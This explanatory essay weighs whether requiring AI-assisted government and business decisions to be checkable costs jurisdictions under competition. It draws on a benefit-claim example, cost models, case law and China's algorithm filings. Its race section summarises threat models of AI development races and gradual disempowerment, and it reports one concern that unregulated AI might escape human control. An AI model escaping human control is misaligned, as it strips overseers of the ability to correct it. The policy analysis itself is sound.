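# Competitive pressure against verifiability requirements in AI-assisted governance

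## What it means to require that an AI-assisted decision can be checked

Public authorities and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or prepare decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, whose visa application needs a second look, and which welfare claim might be false. Operational decision-making is the most common purpose of AI in government bodies, according to a 2024 House of Lords document quoted in *Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025). The software ranges from a short list of fixed rules to models that learn patterns from past cases. Its use is called automated decision-making, whether the software decides alone or materially shapes an official's decision.

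Some governments and firms require that someone other than the decision-maker can check an AI-assisted decision. Checking takes time and money, so critics fear that those who impose this requirement will lose business or investment to rivals who don't, or move more slowly than them. The wider pattern, in which jurisdictions adjust their rules to attract or keep firms, people or investment, is called regulatory competition. Whether the fear is justified depends on what the requirement demands and what counts as losing.

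A verifiability requirement is a duty to make a decision checkable by someone other than its maker. It can take five forms: keeping records, giving reasons, testing a system before use, publishing the fact that the system exists, and having a person or an outside auditor review the results. Most of these forms are older than AI. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, traces records, reason-giving and disclosure in American law back to the railway regulator that Congress created in 1887, and argues that they let judges review expert agencies without matching their expertise. They do not guarantee a correct decision, because a decision can have a complete and truthful record and still be wrong, as Brandes (2026) points out in *Record Sufficiency*. The effort required also depends on how the software is used. Caputo would demand extensive documentation for a system that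 recommends denying disability benefits, but no such documentation for one that sorts incoming mail.

### One benefit claim, two paths

Suppose a part-time cook applies to the local council for housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent. The council runs the application through a model that a software company trained on earlier claims. The model returns a score from 0 to 100, which is higher the more closely the application resembles claims that later turned out to be wrong. The council treats any score above 70 as high risk. The cook scores 81 because the employer pays every four weeks, so two wages arrive in the same calendar month once a year, and the model wrongly counts the second as undeclared income.

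On the first path, the software acts on the score immediately, withholding the payment and sending a standard letter that asks for a year of bank statements. A neighbour who scored 35 gets the money within days. No official has opened either file. The procedure is fast, and most applicants never notice it. But the cook cannot tell what went wrong, and the bank statements will show the same two wages.

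According to Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, one in three British councils once used a roughly similar system called "risk-based verification", with software from private companies and a secret model. Under the rules described by the privacy campaigners at medConfidential (2020), staff could move a claimant into a higher risk group but never into a lower one, and the claimant could not appeal. Three quarters of the checking effort went to the 20% of applicants in the highest group.

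The second path starts from the same score of 81 and adds the five forms of checking one at a time.

Record-keeping comes first because the rest depends on it. The council stores the input data, the model version, the threshold, the score and the name of the official who approved the system. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) shows why such details matter with a hypothetical case. A bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage, and investigators need to know which version was running that day, what its settings were and who approved it. According to the paper, this information is scattered across logs, configuration files and email threads in many organisations.

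Writing a log entry adds almost nothing to the cook's wait. The work is in building the log and getting the supplier to cooperate, and most of it happens before launch. Only people with access to the council's files can use the log, which means council staff and later perhaps an auditor or a judge. The European Union's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" AI, a legal category that covers systems in areas such as welfare, credit and hiring. Deployers, the bodies that use a system, must keep its logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, an annotated text of the rule. The systems must also be able to produce logs, a requirement that starts on 2 December 2027 for uses like these, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

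The cook gains something only when the council adds reasons. The council now explains in its letter that it counted two wages in May, and that with one wage the score would have been 44. The cook may then be able to settle the matter with a phone call. The Court of Justice of the European Union came close to requiring such a letter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit score. The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a formula or a description of every computing step would not.

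A person can understand the reason for a decision and still be unable to use it to challenge the decision. "Your claim resembles earlier false claims" is easy to understand, but resemblance may not be a legal ground for stopping a payment. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) makes this point about public benefits, where people must be able to check an explanation against the statute. It also matters when the agency gives its reason, because under the American case law that Brandes summarises, an agency may later elaborate on the reason it gave for a decision but may not supply a new one.

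A duty to give reasons does not ensure good ones. Brandes examined 25 statements that online platforms had issued, as EU law requires, to explain why they restricted content, and 18 of them had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The figure is only a rough guide because the sample was small and a language model graded it, though Brandes checked the grades. The council can use software to draft the cook's letter in seconds, but it needs longer to make sure the letter gives the real reason and to answer the people who write back.

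Testing the model before use would have caught the problem before the cook applied. The council would have run it on several thousand old claims with known outcomes and counted how many of those rated high-risk were actually wrong. Breaking the results down by group, as Caputo recommends, would have shown that people on four-weekly pay score high far too often. The test produces a report for whoever decides on the purchase, and for a regulator if one asks. It may delay the launch by weeks or months but adds no time to individual claims afterwards.

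An agency's report of its own test can be a poor guide to how a model performs in use. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) piloted its housing-benefit model before using it nationally. *A5/2020* (2020), a DWP circular to councils, reported that reviews led to a change in the benefit in 64% of high-risk cases and 22% of medium-risk cases. The model did worse in national use. Over three years, two thirds of the claims it flagged as potentially high risk were legitimate, according to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). The pilot did not prevent this result, and the public learned of it only because outsiders could request the figures under freedom of information law.

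That is the argument for publishing information about the model. The council enters it in an algorithm register, a public list of the automated systems in use, with a description of its purpose and data. The cook will probably never read the entry, but a journalist might, or an advice centre that has seen six similar letters. The entry takes some days to write and needs updating, but it doesn't delay any claims. Authorities resist publication for other reasons. Mark and Morison report that the French family benefits agency at first refused to release its scoring code, arguing that this would "give fraudsters the keys". They also say that in the Netherlands, only 5% of the AI systems that public bodies reported appeared in the public register.

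Review adds the most time to an individual claim, because an official has to open the file, see two ordinary wages and release the payment. EU data protection law lets people demand such human intervention only against decisions that software takes alone. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, notes that most high-stakes public decisions fall outside that protection because an official formally takes them with the software's advice. The AI Act goes further by giving people a right to an explanation of decisions taken "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* lists 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The Act also requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. An official who sees only a score of 81, has forty more files to clear and needs a manager's consent to depart from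 the score will approve nearly everything. Caputo therefore wants agencies to document whether their reviewers ever use their formal discretion.

An outside auditor, by contrast, draws a thousand decisions from the log and spots the pattern among people on four-weekly pay, and the supplier then corrects the model for all of them. The audit occupies council staff for some weeks but need not delay any payment. Caputo expects such audits to reduce the total burden, since one evaluation of a system can cover many decisions, whereas a human reviewer has to start afresh with every file.

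### Explainable, reconstructable, accountable

People often use "transparent" for three separate properties, and the council could have any one of them without the others.

A system is explainable if someone can understand how it turns data into results. Simple models are the easiest to explain. Busuioc cites research in which models with two or three inputs predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts that draws on 137 inputs. To explain a complex model, engineers can build a simpler one that approximates it, but the approximation may rely on factors that the original did not use.

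A decision is reconstructable if someone can establish afterwards what happened in that one case. Suppose the council's model is a points table that fits on a page, but the council overwrote last month's data. Nobody can then establish how the cook came to score 81, even though the system is easy to explain. If the council instead used a huge neural network and kept a perfect log, it could rerun the claim and get 81 again, but it still wouldn't know why. Rerunning is still useful. The blog post *accountable algorithms* (2016), by researchers who work on such checks, describes how an authority can use cryptography to show that it applied the same rule in every case, without publishing the whole system. The post presents this as a starting point for finding out whether the rule is discriminatory or unlawful.

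All of this depends on honest records. In a survey of 100 practitioners that Brandes cites, some respondents described colleagues who adjusted or falsified records once they knew that others would rely on them. Automatic completeness checks cannot detect this. When Brandes tried them on constructed examples, a false record passed every check.

Busuioc breaks accountability down into information, explanation and the possibility of consequences, and insists that responsibility stays with the humans who build, buy and use a system. Caputo separates understanding a decision from knowing which official or institution is responsible for it. The cook's council might explain its model and reconstruct the score but still not be accountable, if the supplier blames the council's threshold, the council blames the supplier's training data, and nobody can make either of them pay the arrears.

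### Who gets to check

A decision can be checkable by one kind of checker but not by another. The cook needs a short explanation and a deadline for objecting. A judge needs the file as it stood on the day of the decision. Regulators look for patterns across many files and can demand documents that no claimant would see, while the public mostly needs to know that the system exists and how often it errs.

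The difference matters most for trade secrets. In the Austrian credit case, an expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the woman should receive the formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores calculated under the same rule. The credit agency objected that its method was a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that an agency making this objection must show the material to the court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. It also rejected an Austrian rule that normally refused access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The agency therefore has to prove its case to an official bound by secrecy, but need not reveal the formula to its competitors. A firm could reasonably accept this inspection and still object to a duty to publish the formula.

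### What "losing out" could mean

The question is whether a government or firm that requires AI-assisted decisions to be checkable loses something to a rival without such a requirement, and whether the requirement causes the loss. It might lose four things, and evidence of one loss is weak evidence of the others.

A government that imposes a verifiability requirement may lose firms and investment. Researchers could test this by finding companies that moved, cancelled or shrank a project after the requirement took effect, and comparing them with companies in similar places without one. A threat to leave is weaker evidence, because a company gains from the threat if legislators believe it.

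A firm whose AI-assisted decisions must be checkable could lose market share. A lender that has to explain every refusal, for example, might answer customers more slowly than a competitor, or charge more. Comparing prices, approval times and customer numbers would show whether this happens, ideally across firms that sell the same product under different rules.

Public services can become worse than those elsewhere even if no residents leave. The cook can apply to only one council, so it is more useful to compare that council's waiting times, costs and error rates with those of other councils. The number of AI systems in use is a poor substitute for these measures. The council on the first path has the faster procedure, but its tenant is behind on the rent.

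The last fear, of losing power to rival states, is the hardest to test. Mark and Morison find that leading governments now treat AI as a strategic asset for national security as well as for economic competitiveness and public services. But a duty to explain housing-benefit letters governs how councils use software. Anyone claiming that this duty weakens a country would have to show that it slowed the development of the AI that the country's strength depends on.

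Politicians can also weaken a requirement because they expect a loss, such as firms leaving, that never happens. Mark and Morison studied policy documents from 2020 to early 2025 and found that the United States, the European Union and China all began to soften their approach after 2024, in favour of innovation. These documents are good evidence of how governments justified the change, but finding out whether any firm would have left requires evidence from the firms themselves.

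## Why competition might punish such requirements, and why it might not

A lender or a welfare office may have an incentive to skip a check even without rivals, because most of the harm from a wrong decision falls on someone else. Competition can strengthen that incentive or, under some conditions, weaken it.

### What a check is worth, and to whom

Suppose that checking one decision costs *c* in staff time and computing. It also delays the result by *d* days, and each day of delay costs *w*. Without the check, the decision is wrong with probability *p*, and an error causes a loss of *L*. If the check catches every error, society as a whole gains from it when

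*c* + *dw* < *pL*

The left side is the price of the check, and the right side is the average loss it prevents. The decision-maker rarely bears that whole loss. A lender that wrongly refuses a good customer misses out on some interest, while the customer may miss out on a flat or a business. If the decision-maker bears only a share *s* of the loss, it gains from checking when

*c* + *dw* < *spL*

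A check can benefit society but leave the decision-maker who pays for it worse off. Suppose, in an invented example, that a check costs $20 and takes 5 days, with each day of delay costing $2, for a total of $30. If 2% of decisions are wrong and each error causes a $5,000 loss, a check that catches every error prevents an average loss of $100, so society gains $70 per check. But if the decision-maker bears only a tenth of the loss, the check saves it $10 and leaves it $20 worse off. It would check voluntarily only if it bore at least 30% of the loss.

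On the same numbers, society gains from checking any file with an error risk above 0.6%, but the decision-maker gains only above 6%. A self-interested agency would therefore check its riskiest files and skip a broad middle group that society would gain from checking.

The rule overstates the benefit of checking, because real reviewers miss some errors. If the check caught only half of them, society would gain $20 instead of $70. The rule also counts the whole delay as a cost to the decision-maker, although the applicant often does the waiting. Leaving out the $10 for delay would not change the result here, because the decision-maker would still be paying $20 to save $10.

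Competition adds another cost. Suppose that 4% of a lender's applicants would go to a faster rival if they had to wait five days, and that each would have brought in $200 of profit. The lender now loses a further $8 per decision, so it weighs $38 against $10. Most of that $8 is not a loss to society, because the rival earns it. If the law makes every lender check, applicants have nowhere faster to go and the $8 disappears. This is the best argument for a common rule, but the original gap of $20 remains, and lenders will still look for ways to check as little as the law allows.

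Competition also removes the spare profit that lets a conscientious firm pay for checks itself. A monopolist that earns $100 per decision can afford a $20 check out of decency or caution, but a firm that earns $15 can't unless its customers will pay more for a checked decision.

Some customers might notice a lender's errors and take their business elsewhere. The lender would then bear more of the loss, *s* would rise, and competition would favour the careful firm. Much depends on what customers can see. Everyone notices a five-day wait, but few people who are wrongly refused ever learn of the mistake.

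### Choosing where to live and where to incorporate

The theory of competition among governments starts with *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout, 1956), which asked how a government could find out which public services people want. Voters have a reason to understate their wishes and let others pay. Tiebout argued that, at the local level, people reveal their wishes by moving. A family with children picks a suburb that spends heavily on schools, a golfer picks one with a municipal course, and each pays the taxes that go with the choice.

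In this model, a town that taxed residents to pay for careful checking of its decisions would attract people who valued the care, while a town with lower taxes and less careful checking would attract the others. Competition between towns therefore would not push services everywhere down to the lowest standard.

Tiebout's conclusion depends on seven assumptions. People can move freely, know how towns differ, have many towns to choose from, and live on dividends, so no job ties them to a place. One town's services don't affect another's residents. Every town has an optimal size, at which its services cost least per head. Towns below that size try to attract residents, and towns above it try to lose some.

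The part-time cook whose housing-benefit claim the council's model wrongly flagged meets almost none of these conditions. The cook has a local job, can hardly afford to move, and has never heard of the model. However, *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which draws on a survey of more than 500 households, argues that a minority of movers who shop around can put enough pressure on towns to benefit all residents. That is plausible for schools and taxes, which house buyers compare, but much less so for the scoring of benefit claims, which they have no reason to look into. Tiebout's last assumption even suggests that a council may not mind if some claimants give up and leave, because it spends money on each of them.

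A welfare office can't move either, and nobody competes with it for claimants. Competition can punish the office's checks only indirectly, through its budget, its suppliers or politicians who compare it with faster offices elsewhere.

Companies are more mobile, and American company law is a famous test of what follows. A company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law then governs the relationship between its managers and shareholders. In 1974 William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued that this freedom led to a race to the bottom. Loewenstein (2000) recounts his argument in *Delaware as Demon*. Corporation services brought in about a quarter of Delaware's revenue, and at the start of 1973, 40% of the companies traded on the New York Stock Exchange were incorporated there. Since managers choose the state, he argued,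 Delaware had a reason to favour them over shareholders and would adjust its law whenever another state offered managers better terms. Cary wanted the federal government to set minimum protections.

Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that competition between states for incorporations is a race to the top. He argued that investors pay less for shares in a company incorporated in a state whose law treats them badly. The company then raises capital at a higher cost than its competitors, and its profits and share price fall. Eventually someone can buy it cheaply and reincorporate it in a state with better law. Managers who want to keep their jobs will therefore choose a state whose law investors like.

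Cary and Winter disagreed about *s* in the break-even rule. Cary thought that managers bear little of the loss they cause, while Winter thought that they pay for it through the stock market. Winter's mechanism works only if the injured party also sets a price. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model is in this position, because a bad model costs it money and it can offer less for an untested one. But the people the model wrongly rejects buy nothing from the vendor and own none of its shares. So one would expect competition to produce decent tests of how well a model predicts defaults, but much poorer explanations for the people it rejects.

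Loewenstein doubts that states compete as much as either side assumed. In the 25 years after Cary wrote, Delaware's law did not move steadily in favour of managers. Cary and Winter both quoted a New Jersey law-revision committee's warning that protective company laws would "drive corporations out of the state". Loewenstein answers that companies choose where to incorporate separately from where to operate, and that they operate where they find workers, markets and tolerable taxes. More recent events fit Cary better. Tesla moved its charter from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and in March 2025 Delaware loosened its rules on deals in which controlling shareholders have a conflict of interest.

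An AI company can't avoid a verifiability requirement by incorporating elsewhere, because such requirements usually apply where a decision takes effect. The EU's AI Act covers a foreign provider if someone uses its system's output in the EU. A lender that incorporates in Delaware and trains its model in Texas must still comply or stop lending to people in the EU.

A software vendor has more freedom to avoid such requirements than the council it serves. It can decline to bid for a small council's contract that demands logs, and it can move its developers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI as telling a British consultation on AI and copyright that companies choose where to train models partly by "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". It also cites a survey in which 43% of British technology founders said they were actively considering moving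 their headquarters abroad. Stated intentions are weak evidence, and regulation may not fully explain them, since the founders' complaints included a shortage of talent. Still, they show that a country could realistically lose model training and head offices. The decisions about residents, and the duty to make them checkable, would stay.

Delaware's success also suggests that review can attract business. Its Chancery Court hears about 500 business cases a year, according to figures Loewenstein cites. The parties appeal only 5% of its decisions, and the state's Supreme Court upholds three quarters of those and generally rules within about thirty days of submission. Loewenstein thinks managers may well value this when they choose where to incorporate. By the same logic, an AI vendor might prefer a place where an expert regulator answers promptly over one where nobody knows how a court will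 eventually rule.

Roe (2003) argues in *Delaware's Competition* that the main pressure on Delaware comes from the federal government, not from other states, because the federal government can take over any issue that becomes big enough. American states that regulate AI are in a similar position. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, though it did not become law. Google also asked for federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models. A state that weakens its requirements may therefore be reacting to federal pressure, even if no company has left for a neighbouring state.

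### Strict rules that spread through trade

Competition can also spread strict standards. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel describes this happening with car exhaust limits. California set tighter limits than other states, and carmakers that wanted to sell there had to build cleaner cars. Once they had paid for the engineering, they had less reason to oppose similar limits elsewhere, and some reason to welcome them, since competitors without the technology would struggle.

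The legal scholar Anu Bradford later named the European version the Brussels effect and set out five conditions for it. The market must be large, its regulators must be able to enforce the rules, and its politicians must want strict ones. The rules must target something that cannot move away, such as consumers rather than capital. It must also be impractical or expensive for firms to make a separate version of a product for each market.

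AI decisions meet the fourth condition well, since the people they affect stay put. The last condition fits some forms of checking better than others. Once a vendor has built logging into its software and tested the model for European customers, it costs little to ship the same logs and test reports to Canada. But someone has to provide reasons and human review separately for each decision, so a bank can easily give a full explanation to a customer in Vienna and a form letter to one in Houston. If the Brussels effect works for AI decisions, it should spread records and tests more than reasons and review.

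A single council cannot make a vendor redesign its software, because its contract is too small to justify the work. It must either accept the software as it is or join other buyers who want the same logs. The EU has also postponed its requirements for high-risk AI, which gives vendors less reason to adapt their products now.

Governments may also be strict because they want other countries to copy their rules. Fox (2000), in *Antitrust and Regulatory Federalism*, observes this motive in competition law and describes it as a race to be the model for the world, alongside the races to the bottom and to the top. A government in that race may keep a strict rule even if doing so loses it some investment.

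### Races in which caution costs speed

The argument that dominates AI policy needs no one to relocate. A country or company can lose simply by arriving second.

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a simple mathematical model of how competition can penalize precautions. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, the highest score wins, and the chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. Suppose one team has a skill of 0.6 and sets its safety at 1, so it scores −0.4. A less skilled team, at 0.5, sets its safety at 0.8 and scores −0.3. The second team wins, creating a 20% chance of a disaster that the first team would have avoided.

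In this model, extra teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger. Surprisingly, more information about each team's capabilities can also increase it, because a team that knows a rival is close has more reason to cut corners. A later model by The Anh Han and colleagues, which Abiri quotes, has the same trade-off, in that behaving safely takes extra resources and unsafe developers move faster.

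Both models depend on the size of the prize for being first. That prize may be large for the leading AI laboratories, but it isn't for most users of AI decisions. A bank that approves loans two days sooner gains some customers, but its competitors stay in business. A benefits office that decides sooner gains no advantage over the office in the next town.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower process that doesn't require a finishing line. It argues that even a gradual increase in AI capabilities could push people out of the economy and government, as institutions replace them with more competitive machines. Organisations that insist on slower human decisions lose ground to those that don't. As institutions depend less on people, they also have less reason to look after them. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens'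 work less and has less incentive to listen to them. This would lower *s* in the break-even rule and weaken every voluntary check at once.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, examines the mechanisms that would have to produce this "systemic drift". For AI decisions, the mechanism is clearest among firms, because a firm that loses its customers closes. Public offices can survive poor performance for decades, but they still feel the pressure in their staffing, and it falls mainly on the review of every decision. If software prepares 10,000 decisions a day and each official can review 40, reviewing all of them would take 250 officials, while reviewing a random 2% would take five. An agency under pressure could give up full review and keep the random sample.

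Governments that are slow to adopt AI may also lose the capacity to govern. If claimants, lawyers and fraudsters all use AI to produce applications and appeals, an office that reads everything by hand will fall behind, and people will wait longer for money they are owed. This is a serious argument for using AI. Whether it is also an argument against checking AI-assisted decisions depends on how the office measures its capacity. If it issues a thousand decisions and a hundred come back on appeal, its capacity is lower than the thousand suggests.

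Abiri attacks the race argument most directly. "Regulation Sacrifice" is the article's term for the view that countries must give up safety oversight to win. According to Abiri, this view assumes that a burst of speed creates a lasting lead, that regulation slows development enough to matter, and that being first makes a country safer, even after counting the new dangers of hasty development. Abiri rejects all three assumptions, the last on the grounds that unregulated AI would spread tools for cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, and might eventually escape human control.

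The evidence on the first assumption is strong. On a popular ranking in which users compare chatbots' answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. On a test of mathematical problems, the gap shrank from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 within a year. Yet America had about ten times as much AI computing power, and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the convergence to falling costs, the open release of models and researchers changing jobs. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones.

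A defender of speed can use this evidence to argue that if a lead lasts only months, a six-month check could use up all of it. Abiri answers that a country that skipped the check would be accepting permanent risks in exchange for a temporary benefit. This is persuasive unless a few months' lead would decide something important, and Abiri concedes that skipping the check might be rational in that case.

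On the second assumption, Abiri's evidence is more mixed, and much of it comes from other industries. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, starting with a 1992 law that introduced user fees. This shows that the delay *d* depends partly on how many reviewers someone is willing to pay for. Firms in the British financial regulator's "sandbox", where they test new products under supervision, were 50% more likely to raise capital, though some of that difference could arise if the scheme selects promising firms. IBM reported that common data standards cut its data-clearance time by more than half, but it was describing its own programme. Abiri also offers, as early evidence on AI regulation, a survey in which 57% of institutional investors said that clear rules would do most for growth, but the survey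 was about digital assets.

Abiri also gives a counterexample. The Dodd-Frank Act, America's banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. The evidence supports the claim that a well-designed rule need not slow an industry down much, but it doesn't establish that checking AI decisions is free.

### China also checks

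By January 2025, China had been making companies file their algorithms for almost three years. That month David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, complained that the previous administration had held American companies back with its AI order without asking whether China would do the same, and added, "Obviously not." People who make the race argument usually assume, as he did, that rivals don't check.

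China's rules on recommendation algorithms came into force on 1 March 2022. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, they cover any entity that uses such algorithms to provide internet information services. The legal term is broad enough to include software that assigns orders to drivers and couriers. Providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The filing includes the algorithm's type and purpose, a self-assessment for the regulator, and a short description for the public.

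China's rules for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, followed in August 2023. Competition seems to have mattered in this case. According to Abiri, the first draft would have required a licence for every service and a level of accuracy that no developer could have met, but the final version dropped both requirements. It kept the requirements to file algorithms, complete a security assessment and uphold "core socialist values". The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri quotes, thinks that China's lenient approach may give its firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones. The Chinese government deliberates in private, so claims about its motives rest on public statements and comparisons between drafts.

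The duty applies to services offered to the public that have the same potential to influence opinion or mobilise people. Developers file their models through the local regulator. An app that only calls a model already on file needs only a local registration, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* explains. Providers must prominently display the model's name and its filing or registration number, so users can see that the regulator has a file but not what it contains.

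The number of filed services has grown quickly. Cui (2025), in *China Daily*, gives 64 by December 2023 and 302 a year later. The total reached 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 it was 1,245, with another 955 apps and functions registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Foreign companies also file. According to a headline on the page of Yicai's business news report *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), Apple has completed a filing to extend its AI service to tablets and laptops.

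Filing takes time. Regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months in 2023. Abiri reports that most leading Chinese models later got through within weeks, once the paperwork was standard. Officials in Beijing gave a longer average of two months in February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). They said the average had been higher before they began guiding companies individually.

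The regulator may take public services offline if companies skip the filing procedure, and app stores must verify compliance before listing a service, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所, reports that a wider campaign against abuses of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products by July 2026. That figure covers many kinds of violations, so it does not show how many services had failed to file.

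All this has not stopped Chinese AI from growing. *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (Cao, 2026) reports that the country had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, up 141.7% in a year. Chinese developers also closed most of the gap with American models in 2024, when the filing duty already applied to them. Growth might have been faster without the duty, but it applies throughout mainland China, so there is no region there to compare against. The duty may also help domestic firms, because it keeps out foreign chatbots that haven't filed.

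China's filings let the state examine a service before the public uses it, with particular attention to political content it might produce, so an American or European politician who wants to drop pre-launch tests because China has none is mistaken. The filings would be of little use to someone like the cook, though, because they leave no record of how a system decided one person's case. A separate law, the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects them. But that right depends on courts and regulators to enforce it, so the claim that Chinese authorities and firms face less outside scrutiny of individual decisions is harder to dismiss.

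## What checking a decision costs in time, money and accuracy

A duty to give reasons may change which model a lender or council can use, and therefore the model's error rate, *p*. The break-even rule left out this effect because it treated a check as an addition to a finished decision. If a lender has to replace an accurate model with a less accurate one it can explain, *p* rises and the lender wrongly refuses some applicants it would otherwise have approved.

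### Do explainable models predict worse?

Many people expect checkable AI systems to be less accurate. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* says that performance and explainability often conflict, especially in neural networks.

The cook's case shows why that could happen. A points table, the simplest kind of model, adds a fixed number of points for each fact in the file. Suppose it adds 40 points for two wages in one calendar month, because for people on monthly pay a second wage often means a second job. For someone on four-weekly pay, it doesn't suggest a second job, but the table still adds the 40 points unless somebody has written a line for that combination. A neural network, or a model built from hundreds of decision trees, can find such combinations in the data without help, but it may also learn coincidences.

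Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls the trade-off a myth for data like these, where every column already has a meaning. Like Busuioc, Rudin cites COMPAS, which three short rules matched on data from Broward County, Florida. That comparison is weaker than it seems, because experts designed COMPAS from surveys and never trained it on data. Rudin's work on New York City's electricity grid is better evidence. The algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models then helped the team find faults in the data, and its most accurate final predictors were simple. Long questionnaires also make errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error.

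Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, compared opaque and simple models on two public-policy tasks. One was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese pupils would fail, and the other was to predict which of 21,613 houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. On both tasks, the best opaque model beat the best simple one by less than one percentage point of overall accuracy. But a tax office can't inspect every house, so accuracy among the highest-ranked houses matters too. Of the quarter of houses that each model ranked highest, 85% reached that price for the opaque model and 78% for the best simple one, so an office using the simple model would waste 70 more visits per thousand. For the pupils, the two kinds of model tied at 77% on this measure.

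The same researchers asked 336 people working in education or property to predict a model's output and name its most important factor. On average, participants did no better with simple models than with opaque ones, and they found the simple ones more confusing. Many who were shown a decision tree just picked the factor at the top as the most important. So a simple model isn't necessarily easy to understand, although predicting an output is a different skill from noticing that it is wrong.

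Newer methods have narrowed the accuracy gap without closing it. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) start with a large opaque model that can predict from new tables without retraining, and fit one points table to its predictions for the whole dataset. For each new person, the method finds similar past cases and adjusts the points to fit them. The adjusted table makes the prediction, so the points add up exactly to the score. Across 386 evaluations, the method trailed the best opaque model by an average of 1.1 percentage points and beat CatBoost, a popular tree-based model, in 266. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) also reports a gap, 82.87% against 83.33% on 55 datasets, for a method that weights past cases by their similarity to the new one.

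Eisenberg and colleagues' software takes about 27 milliseconds per person to make a prediction and explain it, so computing a reason adds practically no delay. The drawback is that each person gets their own points table. The cook could see that two wages took 40 points off the score, but not why the software chose those past cases for comparison, or why the same fact took only 10 points off a neighbour's score.

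Older simple methods can still fail badly. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results for seven datasets. On one of them, logistic regression, the standard way to build a points table, scores 0.476 out of 1, while the tree-based model XGBoost scores 0.942. On another, the scores are 0.701 and 0.716. An agency can't easily tell in advance how large the gap will be on its own data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions. Methods that search for the shortest possible rules also took much longer to train. An agency that wants an interpretable model therefore has to try several methods, which takes analysts' time before launch.

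A small gain in accuracy can be worth a lot of money. Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2024), in *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, used Danish records to predict which students would complete their degrees. They measured how often a model ranks a random graduate above a random dropout, where guessing gives 50%. Predictions from average school grades and the choice of programme scored up to 64.6%. Logistic regression on more detailed grades scored 68.5%, and a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, scored 69.6%. By their estimate, using logistic regression to decide whom to turn away would raise government revenue by $86 million a year. The transformer would add 136 graduates and another $31 million, so logistic regression, which officials can read, would give Denmark about three quarters of the gain.

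Nielsen and colleagues also estimate that human review would have annual running costs of $16.6 million, of which $15.6 million comes not from salaries but from officials who override the model and make worse choices. These reviewers add errors, which the break-even rule did not allow for because it assumed that reviewers at worst miss them. Because the number of places is fixed, each override also pushes another applicant down the list. However, the estimate values review by its effect on graduation and gives no separate credit for overturning an unlawful refusal.

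### Explanations that backfire

An explanation can change how people behave. The Danish models predicted best when their inputs also included which programmes applicants had listed, and in what order. Applicants who knew this could rearrange their lists to look more promising. Denmark's existing system ignores that information to prevent such manipulation.

Rudin answers that people can game a system only if it is badly designed. Improving a credit score, for example, should mean becoming more creditworthy. That holds when someone pays off a debt, but not when someone reorders a list. The risk of gaming depends largely on whether faking a factor is easier than improving it honestly.

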